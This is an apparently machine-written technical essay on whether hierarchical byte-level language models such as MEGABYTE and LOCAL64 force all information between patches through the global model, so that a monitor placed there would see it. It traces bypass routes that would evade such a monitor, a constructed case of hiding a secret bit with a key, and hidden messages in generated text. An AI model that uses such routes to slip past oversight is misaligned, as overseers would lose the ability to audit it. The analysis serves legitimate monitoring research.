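# Whether information between patches must pass through the global model in hierarchical byte-level language models

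## How patch-based byte models are built, and the claim about the global model

A hierarchical byte-level language model reads text as raw bytes, groups neighbouring bytes into patches, and runs its largest network, the global model, once per patch instead of once per byte. Small networks on either side handle the bytes inside each patch, while the global model relates patches to one another. This suggests that anything one patch contributes to the prediction of another must pass through the global model, so a monitor there would miss nothing that passes between patches. Whether this is true depends on how the small networks connect to the text around them, which differs from model to model.

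### Bytes, tokens and cost

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given the pieces before it. For most models the pieces are tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens before the model receives it. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual size of the list as 30,000 to 300,000 entries and describes problems with using one. The model receives each token as a number that carries no information about the token's letters. A prompt that ends mid-word can produce odd continuations, and a list of limited size tends to favour English.

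A model that reads bytes doesn't need the list of tokens, because every text on a computer is already a string of bytes, and a byte has only 256 possible values. An English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character takes three. But the same text is about four times as long in bytes as in tokens, according to *SpaceByte* (Slagle, 2024).

Sequence length matters because the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, runs every layer at every position. Each layer has an attention step, which combines information from different positions, and a feed-forward step, which processes each position on its own. The computation for attention grows with the square of the length, but Yu, Simig and colleagues (2023) point out in *MEGABYTE* that in models the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model, the feed-forward layers take more than 98 percent of the arithmetic.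 Reducing computation substantially in such models therefore requires running the feed-forward layers less often, since more efficient attention would make little difference.

A network with m parameters uses roughly 2m operations per position. If a large network with G parameters runs once per patch of P bytes, and a small one with S parameters runs on every byte, together they use about 2(G/P + S) operations per byte. One configuration that Yu and colleagues analyse has G = 5.8 billion, S = 604 million and P = 8, which comes to about 2.7 billion operations per byte. Running the large network alone on every byte would take 11.6 billion.

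### The three modules

The local encoder turns the bytes of a patch into a patch vector, a list of numbers that represents the whole patch. In MEGABYTE the encoder looks up an embedding for each byte in a table; other models use a small transformer or something similar. The global model takes the sequence of patch vectors and produces the global output, a vector for the next patch. The local decoder then predicts that patch byte by byte, using the global output and the patch's earlier bytes.

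Maliyawala and Lisal (2026), in *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, trained LOCAL64, a model with 351 million parameters and patches of four bytes. Most of the parameters are in the global model, which has 327 million, while the local decoder has 19 million and the local encoder 4.5 million. For an input of 2,048 bytes, the global model processes 512 patches.

Yu and colleagues explain why the global model can't predict a whole patch by itself, without a decoder. A patch of P bytes has 256^P possible values, over four billion for P = 4, which is too many to assign a probability to each. Predicting the bytes independently would take little compute but give the wrong probabilities. For example, a model that gives "cat" and "dog" equal probability would also give some to "cag" and "dot". A decoder avoids this error because it reads the "c" before it predicts the next letter.

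Models also differ in where they divide text into patches. MEGABYTE starts a new patch every P bytes, even in the middle of a word. SpaceByte does so after spaces and similar characters. The Byte Latent Transformer, or BLT (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024), uses a small auxiliary model to estimate how uncertain the next byte is, and starts a new patch where the uncertainty is high. In the paper's example, the model has to name the composer of the Magic Flute. The first letter of "Mozart" is hard to predict, but the rest is easy once the "M" is there, so the large network is most useful at the start of the word. Other models learn the boundaries during training.

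### Causal attention, windows and caches

In a transformer, only attention moves information between positions (DeLise and Cromelin, 2026, *Thinking Outside the Box*). At each layer, every position holds a state, which is a list of numbers. The layer derives a query from that state and compares it with the keys of other positions. The better the match, the more of the other position's value goes into the new state. Causal attention limits the comparison to the position itself and those before it, so later text doesn't affect earlier states. A sliding window limits it further to the W most recent positions, including the current one.

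During generation, the text grows by one position at a time, and the keys and values of earlier positions stay the same. The software stores them in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. This cache grows with the text under full attention but can stop at W entries under a sliding window. Patches also shrink the cache, because the global model needs only one entry per patch. *Scratchpad Patching* (Zheng, Bashlovkina and colleagues, 2026) reports that with 16 bytes per patch, the cache is one sixteenth the size of a plain byte-level model's.

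Not every local module uses attention. Bolmo's local modules use recurrent layers, which carry a running summary forward from byte to byte and have no window.

### The one-patch delay

A model learns nothing about prediction if it can read the byte it is supposed to predict. Ordinary language models avoid this by running the input one position behind the output. A delay of one byte is not enough for the global model, because it reads whole patches. For example, "The cat sat." splits into the four-byte patches "The ", "cat " and "sat.". If the global model had already read the third patch, its output could reveal every byte in that patch. Designers therefore delay the output by a whole patch, so that the vector that helps to predict patch k depends only on patches up to k − 1. When the local decoder predicts the "t" in "sat.", it uses the global output, which depends on "The cat ", and the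 bytes "s" and "a", which it reads directly.

Nawrot, Tworkowski and colleagues (2021) worked out the size of the delay in *Hierarchical Transformers Are More Efficient Language Models*. Before merging positions into groups of k, they shift the sequence by k − 1 positions beyond the usual one, which is the smallest shift that prevents the leak. Yu and colleagues get the same result by adding a dummy patch at the front and dropping the last patch. Zheng and colleagues describe the rule in terms of input bytes, saying that the model can use the global model's output for a patch only at that patch's last byte. This is consistent with the other descriptions because the model is already predicting the first byte of the next patch at that position.

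The delay causes a problem that Zheng and colleagues call patch lag. Towards the end of a long patch, the decoder is still using a global output computed before the patch began. Because that output contains nothing about the bytes of the current patch, the decoder also needs direct access to recent bytes. How far back that access extends is a design choice, and whether the claim about the global model holds depends on it.

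### How far a stack of windows reaches

The receptive field of a value inside the network is the set of input bytes that can affect it. For a single layer with a sliding window of W positions, the receptive field is those W positions. Stacking layers enlarges it, because each state that a later layer reads already depends on its own window in the layer below.

DeLise and Cromelin derive the growth in a few lines. Let R(l) be the greatest distance back that a state can depend on after l layers. Before any attention a state depends only on its own input, so R(0) = 0. Each new layer can draw on a state W − 1 positions earlier, and that state reaches R(l) positions further still. Hence

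R(l + 1) = R(l) + (W − 1), and after L layers R(L) = L(W − 1).

With two layers and a window of four, the second layer at position 10 reads the first-layer states at positions 7 to 10. The state at position 7 depends on the inputs at positions 4 to 7, so position 10 can depend on an input six positions back (two layers, each reaching back three positions). For a given window, this distance depends on the number of passes, whether or not they use different layers. *LT2* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same induction for a model that repeatedly runs one block of windowed layers over the text.

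In LOCAL64, for example, the local decoder has two layers with a 64-byte window, so it reaches back 2 × 63 = 126 positions. The decoder's input also runs one byte behind its output, so the farthest byte it can reach is 127 places before the predicted one, the figure Maliyawala and Lisal give. With four-byte patches, that span includes bytes from 31 or 32 earlier patches.

This assumes that the window slides across patch boundaries. If it stops at the edge of the patch, the decoder has no direct access to earlier bytes when it processes the patch's first byte. In a four-byte patch, it can then directly access at most three earlier bytes, no matter how many layers it has.

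A receptive field also sets only an upper limit on which bytes can affect a prediction. A byte's influence is how much it changes a trained model's prediction, and only an experiment can measure it. DeLise and Cromelin ran such an experiment on token-based models. They kept a cache of 512 positions, put a secret code early in the prompt, and asked for it after the code's entry had left the cache. The models could then recover the code only from later entries that had absorbed information about it. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 0.5B both had this path from the code to the answer. At the first distance past the cache, Mistral chose the right code out of four in 97 percent of trials, while Qwen did so in 32 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

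### From Hourglass to the models of 2026

The design goes back to Hourglass (Nawrot and colleagues, October 2021), which shortens a sequence, processes the short version and expands it again. MEGABYTE followed in May 2023 and handled sequences of more than a million bytes. SpaceByte (April 2024) and BLT (December 2024) both use patches of variable length. H-Net, from 2025, learns its patch boundaries along with the rest of the network; its conference version is *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2026). Bolmo, from December 2025, converts an existing token-based model into a byte-level one with less than one percent of a typical training budget.

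Much of the work in 2026 varies these designs. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) adapts H-Net to place its boundaries where a tokenizer would. Because generating one byte at a time is slow, *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (Kallini, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) and *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (Owodunni, Okocha and colleagues, 2026) have the decoder produce several bytes at once. Zheng and colleagues try to reduce patch lag by refreshing the global output partway through a patch. *TurboMamba* (2026) runs the global part less often and strengthens the local part to compensate. *Byte Language Models* (2026) instead drops the hierarchy and uses a single flat transformer over bytes, and finds that something like the division into local and global work can still emerge inside it.

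Byte models have had mixed results against token-based models. Pagnoni and colleagues' byte model matched Llama 3, Meta's token-based model, at sizes up to 8 billion parameters. Maliyawala and Lisal trained LOCAL64 and a token-based counterpart on the same text, and the token-based model did better, at 0.916 bits per byte against 0.963. Bits per byte is the average number of bits a model needs to predict each byte, so lower is better. According to Minixhofer and colleagues, every leading language model still used tokens at the end of 2025. In May 2026, Kallini and colleagues still described the adoption of byte-level models as limited.

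### The claim, and why an overseer would want it to be true

The local modules are patch-confined if the encoder reads only the bytes of its own patch and the decoder reads only the bytes of its own patch and the global model's output. Any information that passes between patches then goes through the global model, where an observer can watch it.

The basic form of MEGABYTE fits this description because its local model works on each patch separately and, in the words of Yu and colleagues, "relies on the Global model for long-range information". LOCAL64 has the same three modules but does not fit, because its decoder's window slides across patch boundaries. The three-module layout therefore does not determine whether information between patches must pass through the global model.

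The claim appeals to people responsible for a model's safety because it would give them a known place to look. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists the tasks this would make easier, which are auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. For 2,048 bytes of text, LOCAL64's global model outputs 512 vectors, far fewer than the states of every byte at every layer. If the global model is also the only route between patches, an overseer who establishes that an earlier fact is absent from its output can conclude that the decoder did not get that fact from an earlier patch. The same finding would prove very little if information could take another route.

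Safety researchers already rely on a similar argument. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps must pass through this text, because a transformer has no other way to carry a result from its later layers back to its earlier ones. The paper adds that this does not guarantee that people can understand what passes through.

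That worry is sharper with patches because the global model outputs a vector rather than a sentence. There is some precedent for reading this kind of output. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) studied a Google DeepMind model that drafts a block of text and revises it in repeated passes, with a matrix of numbers carried along with the draft from each pass to the next. They kept only the few most probable tokens at each position in the matrix, and benchmark performance held up. Most of those tokens were guesses at nearby words in the final text. But DiffusionGemma's matrix is by construction a weighted mix of token embeddings, which gave them a natural way to translate it. The basic patch design doesn't require global outputs to take such a form, so even if all information between patches had to pass through the global model, an overseer could be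 left with vectors that nobody knows how to read.

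## What it means for information to have to pass through the global model

We can give the claim about the global model an exact meaning, and so check it against a particular design, by drawing the language model's computation as a graph. Each node is a value that the language model reads or computes, such as a byte, a patch vector or a predicted probability. An arrow runs from one value to another if the language model calculates the second directly from the first.

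### Paths and cuts

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) treats a language model's internal values as variables in a causal graph. Causal attention fixes the direction of the arrows, so a value at a later position never causes a value at an earlier one. Information can travel only along an unbroken chain of arrows, called a path.

A cut is a set of nodes that every path from earlier patches to the current prediction must pass through. Proving that a set is a cut requires accounting for every arrow, since a single path that avoids the set is enough to disprove it.

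Some cuts always exist but are of little use. The bytes of the earlier patches are one example, but monitoring them gives access only to the text and none of the model's processing. The global output would be a more useful cut, because it comes after the large network's computation and before the local decoder turns the result into bytes.

The earlier example "the cat sat." has three patches, "the ", "cat " and "sat.", with patch vectors e1, e2 and e3. The decoder uses the global output g3 to predict "sat.". Because of the one-patch delay, g3 depends on e1 and e2 but not on e3.

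Under the strict wiring, both local modules are patch-confined, so the decoder reads only g3 and the bytes of "sat." that come before the one it is predicting. There is then one route from "cat " to the last patch:

"cat " → e2 → global model → g3 → local decoder → "sat."

The route from "the " differs only inside the global model, where attention must carry information from the position of e1 to that of e2. This route also ends in g3, so g3 alone is a cut.

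A decoder normally runs one byte behind its output, so when it predicts the "s" that starts a new patch, its latest input would be the space at the end of "cat ", in the previous patch. The strict wiring replaces that input with a fixed start vector. Otherwise, one byte would cross every patch boundary without passing through the global model, even if the decoder's attention never crossed it.

*From Characters to Tokens* (2025) gives the strict form as three equations. The encoder independently maps each patch to a vector, a large transformer relates the vectors, and each prediction depends only on one global state and the earlier part of the same patch.

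### Early mixing

Now suppose the local encoder also reads a few bytes before the patch. It still can't read ahead, because g3 would then contain information about the bytes the model has to predict. But the vector for "cat " can now contain information about "the ".

The route from "cat " to the last patch is the same as before:

"cat " → e2 → global model → g3 → local decoder → "sat."

The bytes of "cat " can also affect e3, but e3 enters the global model too late to help predict "sat." and would matter only for a fourth patch. The change concerns "the ", which now has two ways into the global model:

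"the " → e1 → global model → g3 → local decoder → "sat."

"the " → e2 → global model → g3 → local decoder → "sat."

Both lead to g3, so g3 is still a cut. But early mixing makes it harder to tell which patch vector holds which information. An investigator who wants to know whether the prediction of "sat." depended on "the " might replace e1 with a blank vector and run the model again. Under the strict wiring, this removes "the " completely. With early mixing, the prediction might barely change because e2 still contains the relevant information, and the investigator could wrongly conclude that "the " had no effect. A monitor that reads only g3 doesn't have this problem, since g3 combines information from all earlier patches under either wiring.

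This assumes that the encoder's byte-level states go only to the global model. If a skip connection also sends them to the decoder, they can carry information about earlier patches that bypasses g3.

### A bypass

LOCAL64 has no early mixing, because its encoder processes each patch of four bytes separately. But all of "the cat sat." fits inside its decoder's 64-byte sliding window. There are therefore two routes from "cat " to the last patch:

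"cat " → e2 → global model → g3 → local decoder → "sat."

"cat " → local decoder → "sat."

The shorter route bypasses g3, so g3 alone is no longer a cut. A cut would also have to include the decoder's own record of the earlier bytes.

LOCAL64 also has a less obvious route around g3. Maliyawala and Lisal attach the global output for each patch to all four of that patch's positions in the decoder. The positions for "cat " therefore contain g2, which depends on "the ", and the decoder can read those positions when it predicts "sat.":

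"the " → e1 → global model → g2 → decoder states for "cat " → "sat."

This route goes through the global model, but a monitor on g3 would still miss the information because it left the global model one patch earlier.

### Three versions of the claim

The weakest meaning of "must pass through the global model" is that every path between patches touches some part of the global model. This rules out a bypass, but the cut (a set of states that includes at least one on every path) might be spread throughout the network, and a monitor would have to cover all of it.

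*KazByte* (2026), which adapts the language model Qwen2.5-7B to Kazakh text in bytes, describes a decoder that may satisfy the weak version but no stronger one. The decoder uses attention to read the global outputs for several patches, so a fact missing from the newest output could still come from an older one. The paper says a mask lets the decoder read bytes only from the current patch, so every path between patches would enter the global model. But its prediction formula includes all earlier bytes in the decoder's inputs, and a decoder built that way would have a bypass.

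A stronger version is that every path passes through the single global output for the current patch, which gives an overseer one vector to examine per patch. A fact missing from g3 may still be elsewhere in the model, because the global model keeps keys and values for earlier patches and can put the fact into g4 or any later output. The overseer therefore has to examine every output as it appears.

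The strongest version adds that the output is narrow, meaning that it can hold only a small amount of information. The way the model's parts are connected doesn't guarantee this. In LOCAL64, the global output consists of 1,024 numbers. Maliyawala and Lisal used 16-bit numbers in training, so the output holds 16,384 bits, or 2,048 bytes. LOCAL64 trains on sequences of 2,048 bytes, so a single global output could in principle hold a verbatim copy of the entire text. A token in a written chain of thought carries much less information. Google's Gemma 3 models have a vocabulary of 262,144 (2^18) tokens, so one token can carry at most 18 bits.

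A trained model may not use all the capacity it has, and an experiment can show how much it needs. Engels and colleagues could cut DiffusionGemma's matrix to eight tokens per position, or to the tokens with a probability above 3 percent, before benchmark results got worse. Restricting a byte model's global outputs in a similar way would show whether the model needs them to carry much information.

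A narrow output can still be unreadable, however. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) consider a rule that would count any point where a model outputs only a few bits at a time as an interpretable bottleneck. It would accept a model that reasons in invented symbols unrelated to human language. It would also be hard to enforce, because one step could compute thousands of bits and store them in a cache for later steps to output a few at a time. They suggest limiting the total number of bits to a fixed fraction of the total computation, but they don't adopt the rule as their main definition.

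### The argument for a monitor at the global output

The case for monitoring the global output is strongest when it relies on the single-output version of the claim. It has four premises:

1. The local modules are patch-confined.
2. Therefore, given the global output and the bytes of the patch so far, the prediction is independent of earlier patches.
3. A monitor can read the global output.
4. Any behaviour worth catching depends on information from earlier patches.

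If all four premises are true, a monitor at the global output can detect the information from earlier patches that any such behaviour depends on. Premise 2 follows from premise 1 by a short derivation. Premises 3 and 4 are about monitoring tools and behaviour, so a diagram of the architecture can't show whether they are true.

Let E be all the bytes of earlier patches, G the global output for the current patch, B the bytes of the current patch so far, and Y the next byte. The global output is a function of the earlier bytes, G = f(E). A patch-confined decoder computes its probabilities from G and B alone, so

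P(Y | E, B) = d(G, B), where d stands for the decoder's calculation.

The earlier bytes enter the right-hand side only through G. If two different texts lead to the same G, and the same bytes B follow, the model makes the same prediction for both. The software then samples the next byte from the predicted probabilities without using E. So once G and B are known, E provides no further information about Y.

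Information theory turns this into a limit on how much can get through. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y, on average. Premise 2 says that I(E; Y | G, B) = 0, where the bar means that G and B are already known. The chain rule for mutual information then gives

I(E; G, Y | B) = I(E; G | B) + I(E; Y | G, B) = I(E; G | B).

Knowing both G and Y reveals at least as much about E as knowing Y alone. Hence

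I(E; Y | B) ≤ I(E; G | B).

This is the data processing inequality. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, proves it in the same way for any three variables where the first affects the last only through the middle one. Here it means that the predicted byte can't contain more information about earlier patches than the global output does. If the output has n bits, the byte can contain at most n bits of information about those patches. For a global output as large as LOCAL64's, this limit would be 16,384 bits, which doesn't restrict a patch of 32 bits.

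The derivation uses only the half of premise 1 that requires the decoder to be patch-confined. It assumes nothing about how f processes the earlier bytes, so the encoder can read across patch boundaries. This is the formal reason that early mixing leaves the cut intact but a bypass breaks it.

The derivation also shows that the monitor needs both G and B. Tulsiani gives an example with two independent random bits and a third that is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. The third bit alone gives no information about either of the other two, but together with one of them it determines the other. A global model could in principle combine a secret bit from far back in the text with a random-looking "key" bit in the same way. Because B is ordinary text, the monitor can read the key if it is in the current patch.

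With a bypass, the key could instead be in a recent patch that the decoder reads directly. The decoder could then recover the secret even though G contains no detectable trace of it. This case is constructed, but it shows that when there is a bypass, failing to find a fact in G doesn't prove that the decoder lacks it, even if the fact is too far back for the bypass to reach. The monitor has to consider G together with all the text in the decoder's window.

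### Generated bytes that return as input

During generation, every byte the model produces becomes part of its input, which creates additional paths. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, handle this by joining many copies of the network into a single large graph, with the outputs of earlier copies connected to the inputs of later ones. Doing the same for "the cat sat." under the strict wiring adds paths such as these:

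"cat " → e2 → global model → g3 → "s" → local decoder → "a"

"the " → e1 → global model → g2 → "cat " → e2 → global model → g3 → "sat."

During generation, bytes generated in earlier patches can still affect the current patch only through the global model, by way of g3. The first byte of the current patch depends on earlier patches only through g3. Each later byte depends on g3 and on the preceding bytes in the patch, which themselves depend on earlier patches only through g3.

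With LOCAL64's wiring there is also a path that misses g3:

"the " → e1 → global model → g2 → "cat " → local decoder → "sat."

The model has, in effect, written something down and read it back through the decoder's window. This bypasses g3, but the information crosses the patch boundary as text that an overseer can read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count generated tokens as interpretable for a similar reason. They also warn that a transformer can hide messages in ordinary-looking text, and they expect that enough training for that purpose would succeed, so the overseer might not understand everything the text conveys.

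### Two tests

One way to look for a bypass is to hold the global model's outputs fixed, change an earlier byte and check whether any prediction changes. The method comes from causal inference. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) defines the direct effect of one event on another as the effect that remains when all the variables between them stay constant. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applies this idea to gender bias in language models by changing a word such as "nurse" to "man" while keeping a chosen internal component at its original value. Any remaining change in bias must have come through another route.

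For the example text, the test has three steps:

1. Run the model on "the cat sat." and save the global outputs.
2. Run it on "thy cat sat.", but replace the new global outputs with the saved ones.
3. Compare the probabilities that the two runs give for each byte of "sat.".

Under the strict wiring, the two runs' predictions are identical. If they differ by more than a rounding error, information from "the " has reached the decoder without passing through the global model. Both runs must use the given text, not text the model generates. Otherwise, the runs could generate different first letters, and that difference would change the later predictions, which would look like a bypass even in a strict model.

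Which version of the claim the test examines depends on which global outputs are replaced. Replacing all of them reveals paths that avoid the global outputs, while replacing only g3 also reveals paths through older outputs, such as LOCAL64's route through g2.

Finding no change is weaker evidence than finding one. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, which works for that patient only in combination with aspirin. If the experimenter holds aspirin at its untreated level of zero, the drug appears to have no direct effect, but the effect appears when aspirin is held at a higher level. Similarly, a bypass might affect the prediction only for some values of g3. The experimenter should therefore repeat the test on many texts and substitute global outputs from unrelated texts.

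Training may also have left a bypass almost unused. To check whether one exists at all, the experimenter can run the test on an untrained copy with random weights, where a bypass is unlikely to have exactly zero effect. Proving that there is no bypass requires inspecting the model's code, because no finite number of trials can rule one out.

The other test is to stop the model just after "cat " and list everything the software keeps for later, noting which module will use each item. In the strict model, the list contains g3 and the global model's keys and values, but nothing from the local decoder, which starts every patch afresh. Early mixing may add some recent encoder states, which only the encoder uses. LOCAL64 adds the decoder's keys and values for the eight bytes so far, and in a longer text for up to 63 earlier positions in each of its two layers. Any information about earlier bytes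 that the decoder keeps from one patch to the next is a potential bypass.

The text itself also belongs on the list. A program could discard the decoder's cache and recompute it from the saved bytes, which would give the same predictions and leave the bypass in place. Sheffield and colleagues similarly note that Mamba, a recurrent design, usually runs with a hidden state updated at every token, but that the same result can be computed from the previous tokens alone. An empty cache therefore doesn't prove that the wiring is strict if the decoder can still read earlier text.

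### How opaque serial depth differs

Opaque serial depth also concerns paths and bottlenecks, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2026 for a different purpose, to estimate how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do without showing any of it in a form people can interpret.

The definition of opaque serial depth treats a model as a circuit of simple operations, each of which takes one or two numbers. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output, and the depth of a model is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Some nodes count as interpretable, usually the input and the generated tokens. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth needed to compute any interpretable node from other interpretable nodes, with no interpretable nodes in between.

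Their worked example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The first hidden layer takes two steps, a multiplication and an activation function. The second takes four because it must also add four numbers in pairs, which takes two rounds. The output takes three, for a total depth of nine. The same method gives an upper bound of 4,490 for the smallest Gemma 3 model at its full text length. Longer texts add little to the depth of a transformer because the number of rounds needed for a sum grows only with the logarithm of the number of terms. In a recurrent network, depth can grow in proportion to the length of the text.

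The result depends heavily on which nodes count as interpretable. For DiffusionGemma, Engels and colleagues calculated a depth of at most 608,016 if the information carried between passes is not interpretable and at most 23,571 if it is. The corresponding Gemma 4 model has a depth of at most 21,235, so DiffusionGemma's upper bound is 28.6 times as large in the first case and 1.1 times as large in the second.

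Sheffield and colleagues, who published an earlier version of their work in September 2026, propose a stricter rule that developers can apply before they train a model. Outputs count as interpretable only if the model first learned to produce them by imitating material that humans can understand, and if virtually all possible outputs have meanings that come from that training or that people assigned. Developers also must not modify the model to treat the outputs as another kind of data, or send error signals back through these points to adjust the model in later training. The resulting measure, NLS depth, allows each step to be any function of two 32-bit values, so the count for the same Gemma 3 model falls to 1,954.

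Under this rule, DiffusionGemma's matrix is opaque, even though Engels and colleagues could read much of it. Sheffield and colleagues expect that kind of reading to become less effective as models grow. The global output of an ordinary patch model would also be opaque, because it is a vector trained to be useful to the decoder. A perfect cut at the global output would therefore not reduce the model's NLS depth.

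A low depth also would not show that there is a cut, because depth measures only the longest path and a cut has to block every path, including the shortest. In LOCAL64, the longest path runs through the 26 layers of the global model and then the two layers of the decoder, while the bypass uses only the decoder. Confining the decoder to its patch would make g3 a cut but leave the depth almost unchanged.

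Depth is also a poor measure of how much information a path carries. Sheffield and colleagues found that 12,200 steps of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's depth come from a repeated normalization that handles only 16 numbers at a time. They regard this as a flaw in their measure. Conversely, a bypass can copy a password from the previous patch in a single attention step, which hardly affects the depth, but a monitor that reads only the global output could miss it.

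## MEGABYTE: a local model confined to its patch, and the option that lifts the limit

In MEGABYTE's basic form, information between patches must pass through the global model, because the local decoder reads only the bytes of its own patch and the global model's output. An option called cross-patch attention also lets the local decoder read the previous patch, so information from that patch can bypass the global model. When Yu and colleagues removed parts of the design one at a time to test them, they started from a full model that included this option.

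### The basic model, step by step

Yu and colleagues trained one of their models on the LaTeX source of arXiv papers, using inputs of 8,192 bytes. Each input is divided into 1,024 patches of eight bytes. In the equations below, x(k, p) is the byte at position p of patch k. Patches are numbered from 1, and positions from 0 to P − 1, where P is the patch length.

The encoder looks up each byte in a table A and adds a vector for the byte's place in the text:

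u(k, p) = A[x(k, p)] + position vector

It joins the P results end to end to form the patch vector:

e(k) = [u(k, 0), u(k, 1), …, u(k, P − 1)]

In the arXiv model each byte contributes 256 numbers, so the patch vector has 2,048. Joining the byte vectors end to end keeps them separate and in order. LOCAL64's encoder instead averages its four byte vectors into one.

A trainable start vector at the front of the sequence produces the one-patch delay:

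g(1), g(2), …, g(K) = Global(start, e(1), …, e(K − 1))

Attention in the global model is causal, so g(k) depends on e(1) to e(k − 1) and on no later patch.

The global output g(k) is as wide as a patch vector, and the model cuts it into P slices, one for each position in the patch. A matrix W converts each slice to the width of the local decoder, which is 1,024 in the arXiv model. The model then adds an embedding of the preceding byte from a second table, C. The first position has no preceding byte within the patch, so it gets a padding vector that is the same for every patch:

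v(k, 0) = W g(k)[0] + padding

v(k, p) = W g(k)[p] + C[x(k, p − 1)] for p from 1 to P − 1

The local decoder is a transformer, with 18 layers in the arXiv model. It runs on the P vectors of a single patch:

s(k, 0), …, s(k, P − 1) = Local(v(k, 0), …, v(k, P − 1))

To predict x(k, p), the model compares s(k, p) with the entry for each possible byte in table C and converts the resulting scores into probabilities.

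For the patch "sat." in "the cat sat.", the decoder receives padding, "s", "a" and "t" at its four positions, each with a slice of g3. It predicts "s", "a", "t" and the full stop.

The pseudocode that accompanies the equations separates the patches by making each one its own entry in the batch before the local decoder runs. A batch is usually a set of unrelated texts that the hardware processes at the same time, and attention never connects one entry with another. The decoder therefore handles an input of 8,192 bytes as if it were 1,024 unrelated texts of eight bytes each.

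### Why the global output is a cut

Premise 1 of the argument for a monitor was that both local modules are confined to a single patch. For the encoder, this is clear from the equations, because e(k) contains only the bytes of patch k and position vectors that are the same for every text.

The decoder has many layers, so we need a short proof that, after any number of them, the state at position p depends only on slices 0 to p of g(k) and on bytes x(k, 0) to x(k, p − 1).

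- Before the first layer, the state is v(k, p). It contains slice p and either the padding or byte x(k, p − 1), so the statement is true.
- Suppose the statement is true after l layers. In the next layer, causal attention at position p combines the states at positions 0 to p of the same patch. None of these contains anything beyond slices 0 to p and bytes x(k, 0) to x(k, p − 1). The feed-forward step works on one position at a time and adds no new input. The statement is therefore still true after l + 1 layers.

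The conversion to probabilities uses only table C, which is fixed after training. The decoder is therefore confined to its patch, and adding layers doesn't extend its reach as it would with a sliding window.

Premise 2 follows because the global output depends only on earlier patches, so G = f(E), and the prediction depends only on that output and the bytes of the patch so far, so it has the form d(G, B). These are the two conditions the derivation in the previous section required. The basic model therefore satisfies the single-output version of the claim, in which every path from earlier patches passes through g(k).

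The proof also shows that position p can use only slices 0 to p, so the first byte of a patch depends on earlier patches only through slice 0, which has 256 numbers in the arXiv model. An investigator explaining an unexpected first byte can therefore ignore the other seven eighths of the global output. Information in the last slice can affect only the last byte.

### The first byte of a patch

One equation in the paper doesn't fit this account. In the main text, Yu and colleagues define the decoder's input with a formula that adds the embedding of the preceding byte at every position, including the first in each patch. Read literally, the formula lets information from one byte bypass the global model, which a fixed start vector would prevent, and premise 1 is false.

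The formula is almost certainly incomplete. It can't apply to the first byte of the text, which has no byte before it. The sentence before the formula describes a trainable padding vector that offsets the bytes within a patch. Yu and colleagues list the padding and the preceding byte as separate cases in their summary of all the equations. The pseudocode also divides the text into patches, then adds a padding symbol to the front of each patch and drops the patch's last byte. The NeurIPS version of the paper has the same short formula and the same fuller summary.

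The pseudocode differs from the equations in two other ways, neither of which creates a route between patches. It leaves out the matrix W, and it pads with a symbol numbered 0 rather than a separate trainable vector.

A programmer who worked from the short formula could still build a model with a one-byte bypass, and the test described earlier would miss it. That test changes "the cat sat." to "thy cat sat." while keeping the global outputs fixed. The predictions for "sat." would stay the same, because the only byte before "sat." that reaches the decoder directly is the space after "cat". The tester would have to change that space to find the bypass.

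The padding also means that, in the basic model, the last byte of every patch enters only the global model. The decoder's inputs for "cat " are padding, "c", "a" and "t", and its inputs for "sat." start with padding again, so the decoder predicts the space but never reads it.

### The convolutional encoder is early mixing

With fixed patches, the same word gets a different patch vector depending on where the boundaries fall, so the model may have to relearn the word's meaning for each offset. To reduce this problem, Yu and colleagues tried an encoder with causal convolutions, layers that combine each position with a fixed number of positions before it. They stacked layers with filter sizes of 3, 5 and 7 and applied them to the byte embeddings before dividing the text into patches.

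A causal filter of size f reaches f − 1 positions back, so one layer of each size reaches 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 bytes back. With eight-byte patches, the vector for a patch can contain information about the whole previous patch and half of the one before it.

This lets information cross patch boundaries in the encoder, but g(k) is still a cut. The convolutions are causal, so the vectors that g(k) depends on contain nothing from patch k. The convolutions' output goes only to the global model, while the decoder looks up its bytes in the separate table C.

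The convolutions barely changed the results. The score on arXiv papers stayed at 0.6871 bits per byte, while the scores on audio and images improved by 0.002 and 0.003. Yu and colleagues call this a slight improvement. A designer who wants to keep patches separate in the global model's input could leave out the convolutions and get almost the same scores.

### How cross-patch attention works

Yu and colleagues introduce cross-patch attention as a cheap way to give the local decoder more context. In every layer of the decoder, the positions of a patch can attend to the last r positions of the previous patch as well as to their own. The model does this by adding the keys and values of those r positions to the patch's own. (The paper has "keys and queries" here, presumably a slip, since attention would have no use for the old queries.)

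When the decoder predicts "sat.", it can then read its own states for "cat ":

"cat " → local decoder → "sat."

This path bypasses the global model, so even the weakest version of the claim is false. Its stated purpose is to let the global model "focus on a longer-range context", so the decoder is meant to handle some of the short-range information itself.

Training can also shape what information passes along this path. Yu and colleagues compare the method with Transformer-XL, an earlier design that reuses stored states from the preceding stretch of text, and note that theirs is fully differentiable. Training can therefore use the prediction error on one patch to adjust how the decoder computes its states for the previous patch, making those states more useful for predicting the patch that follows.

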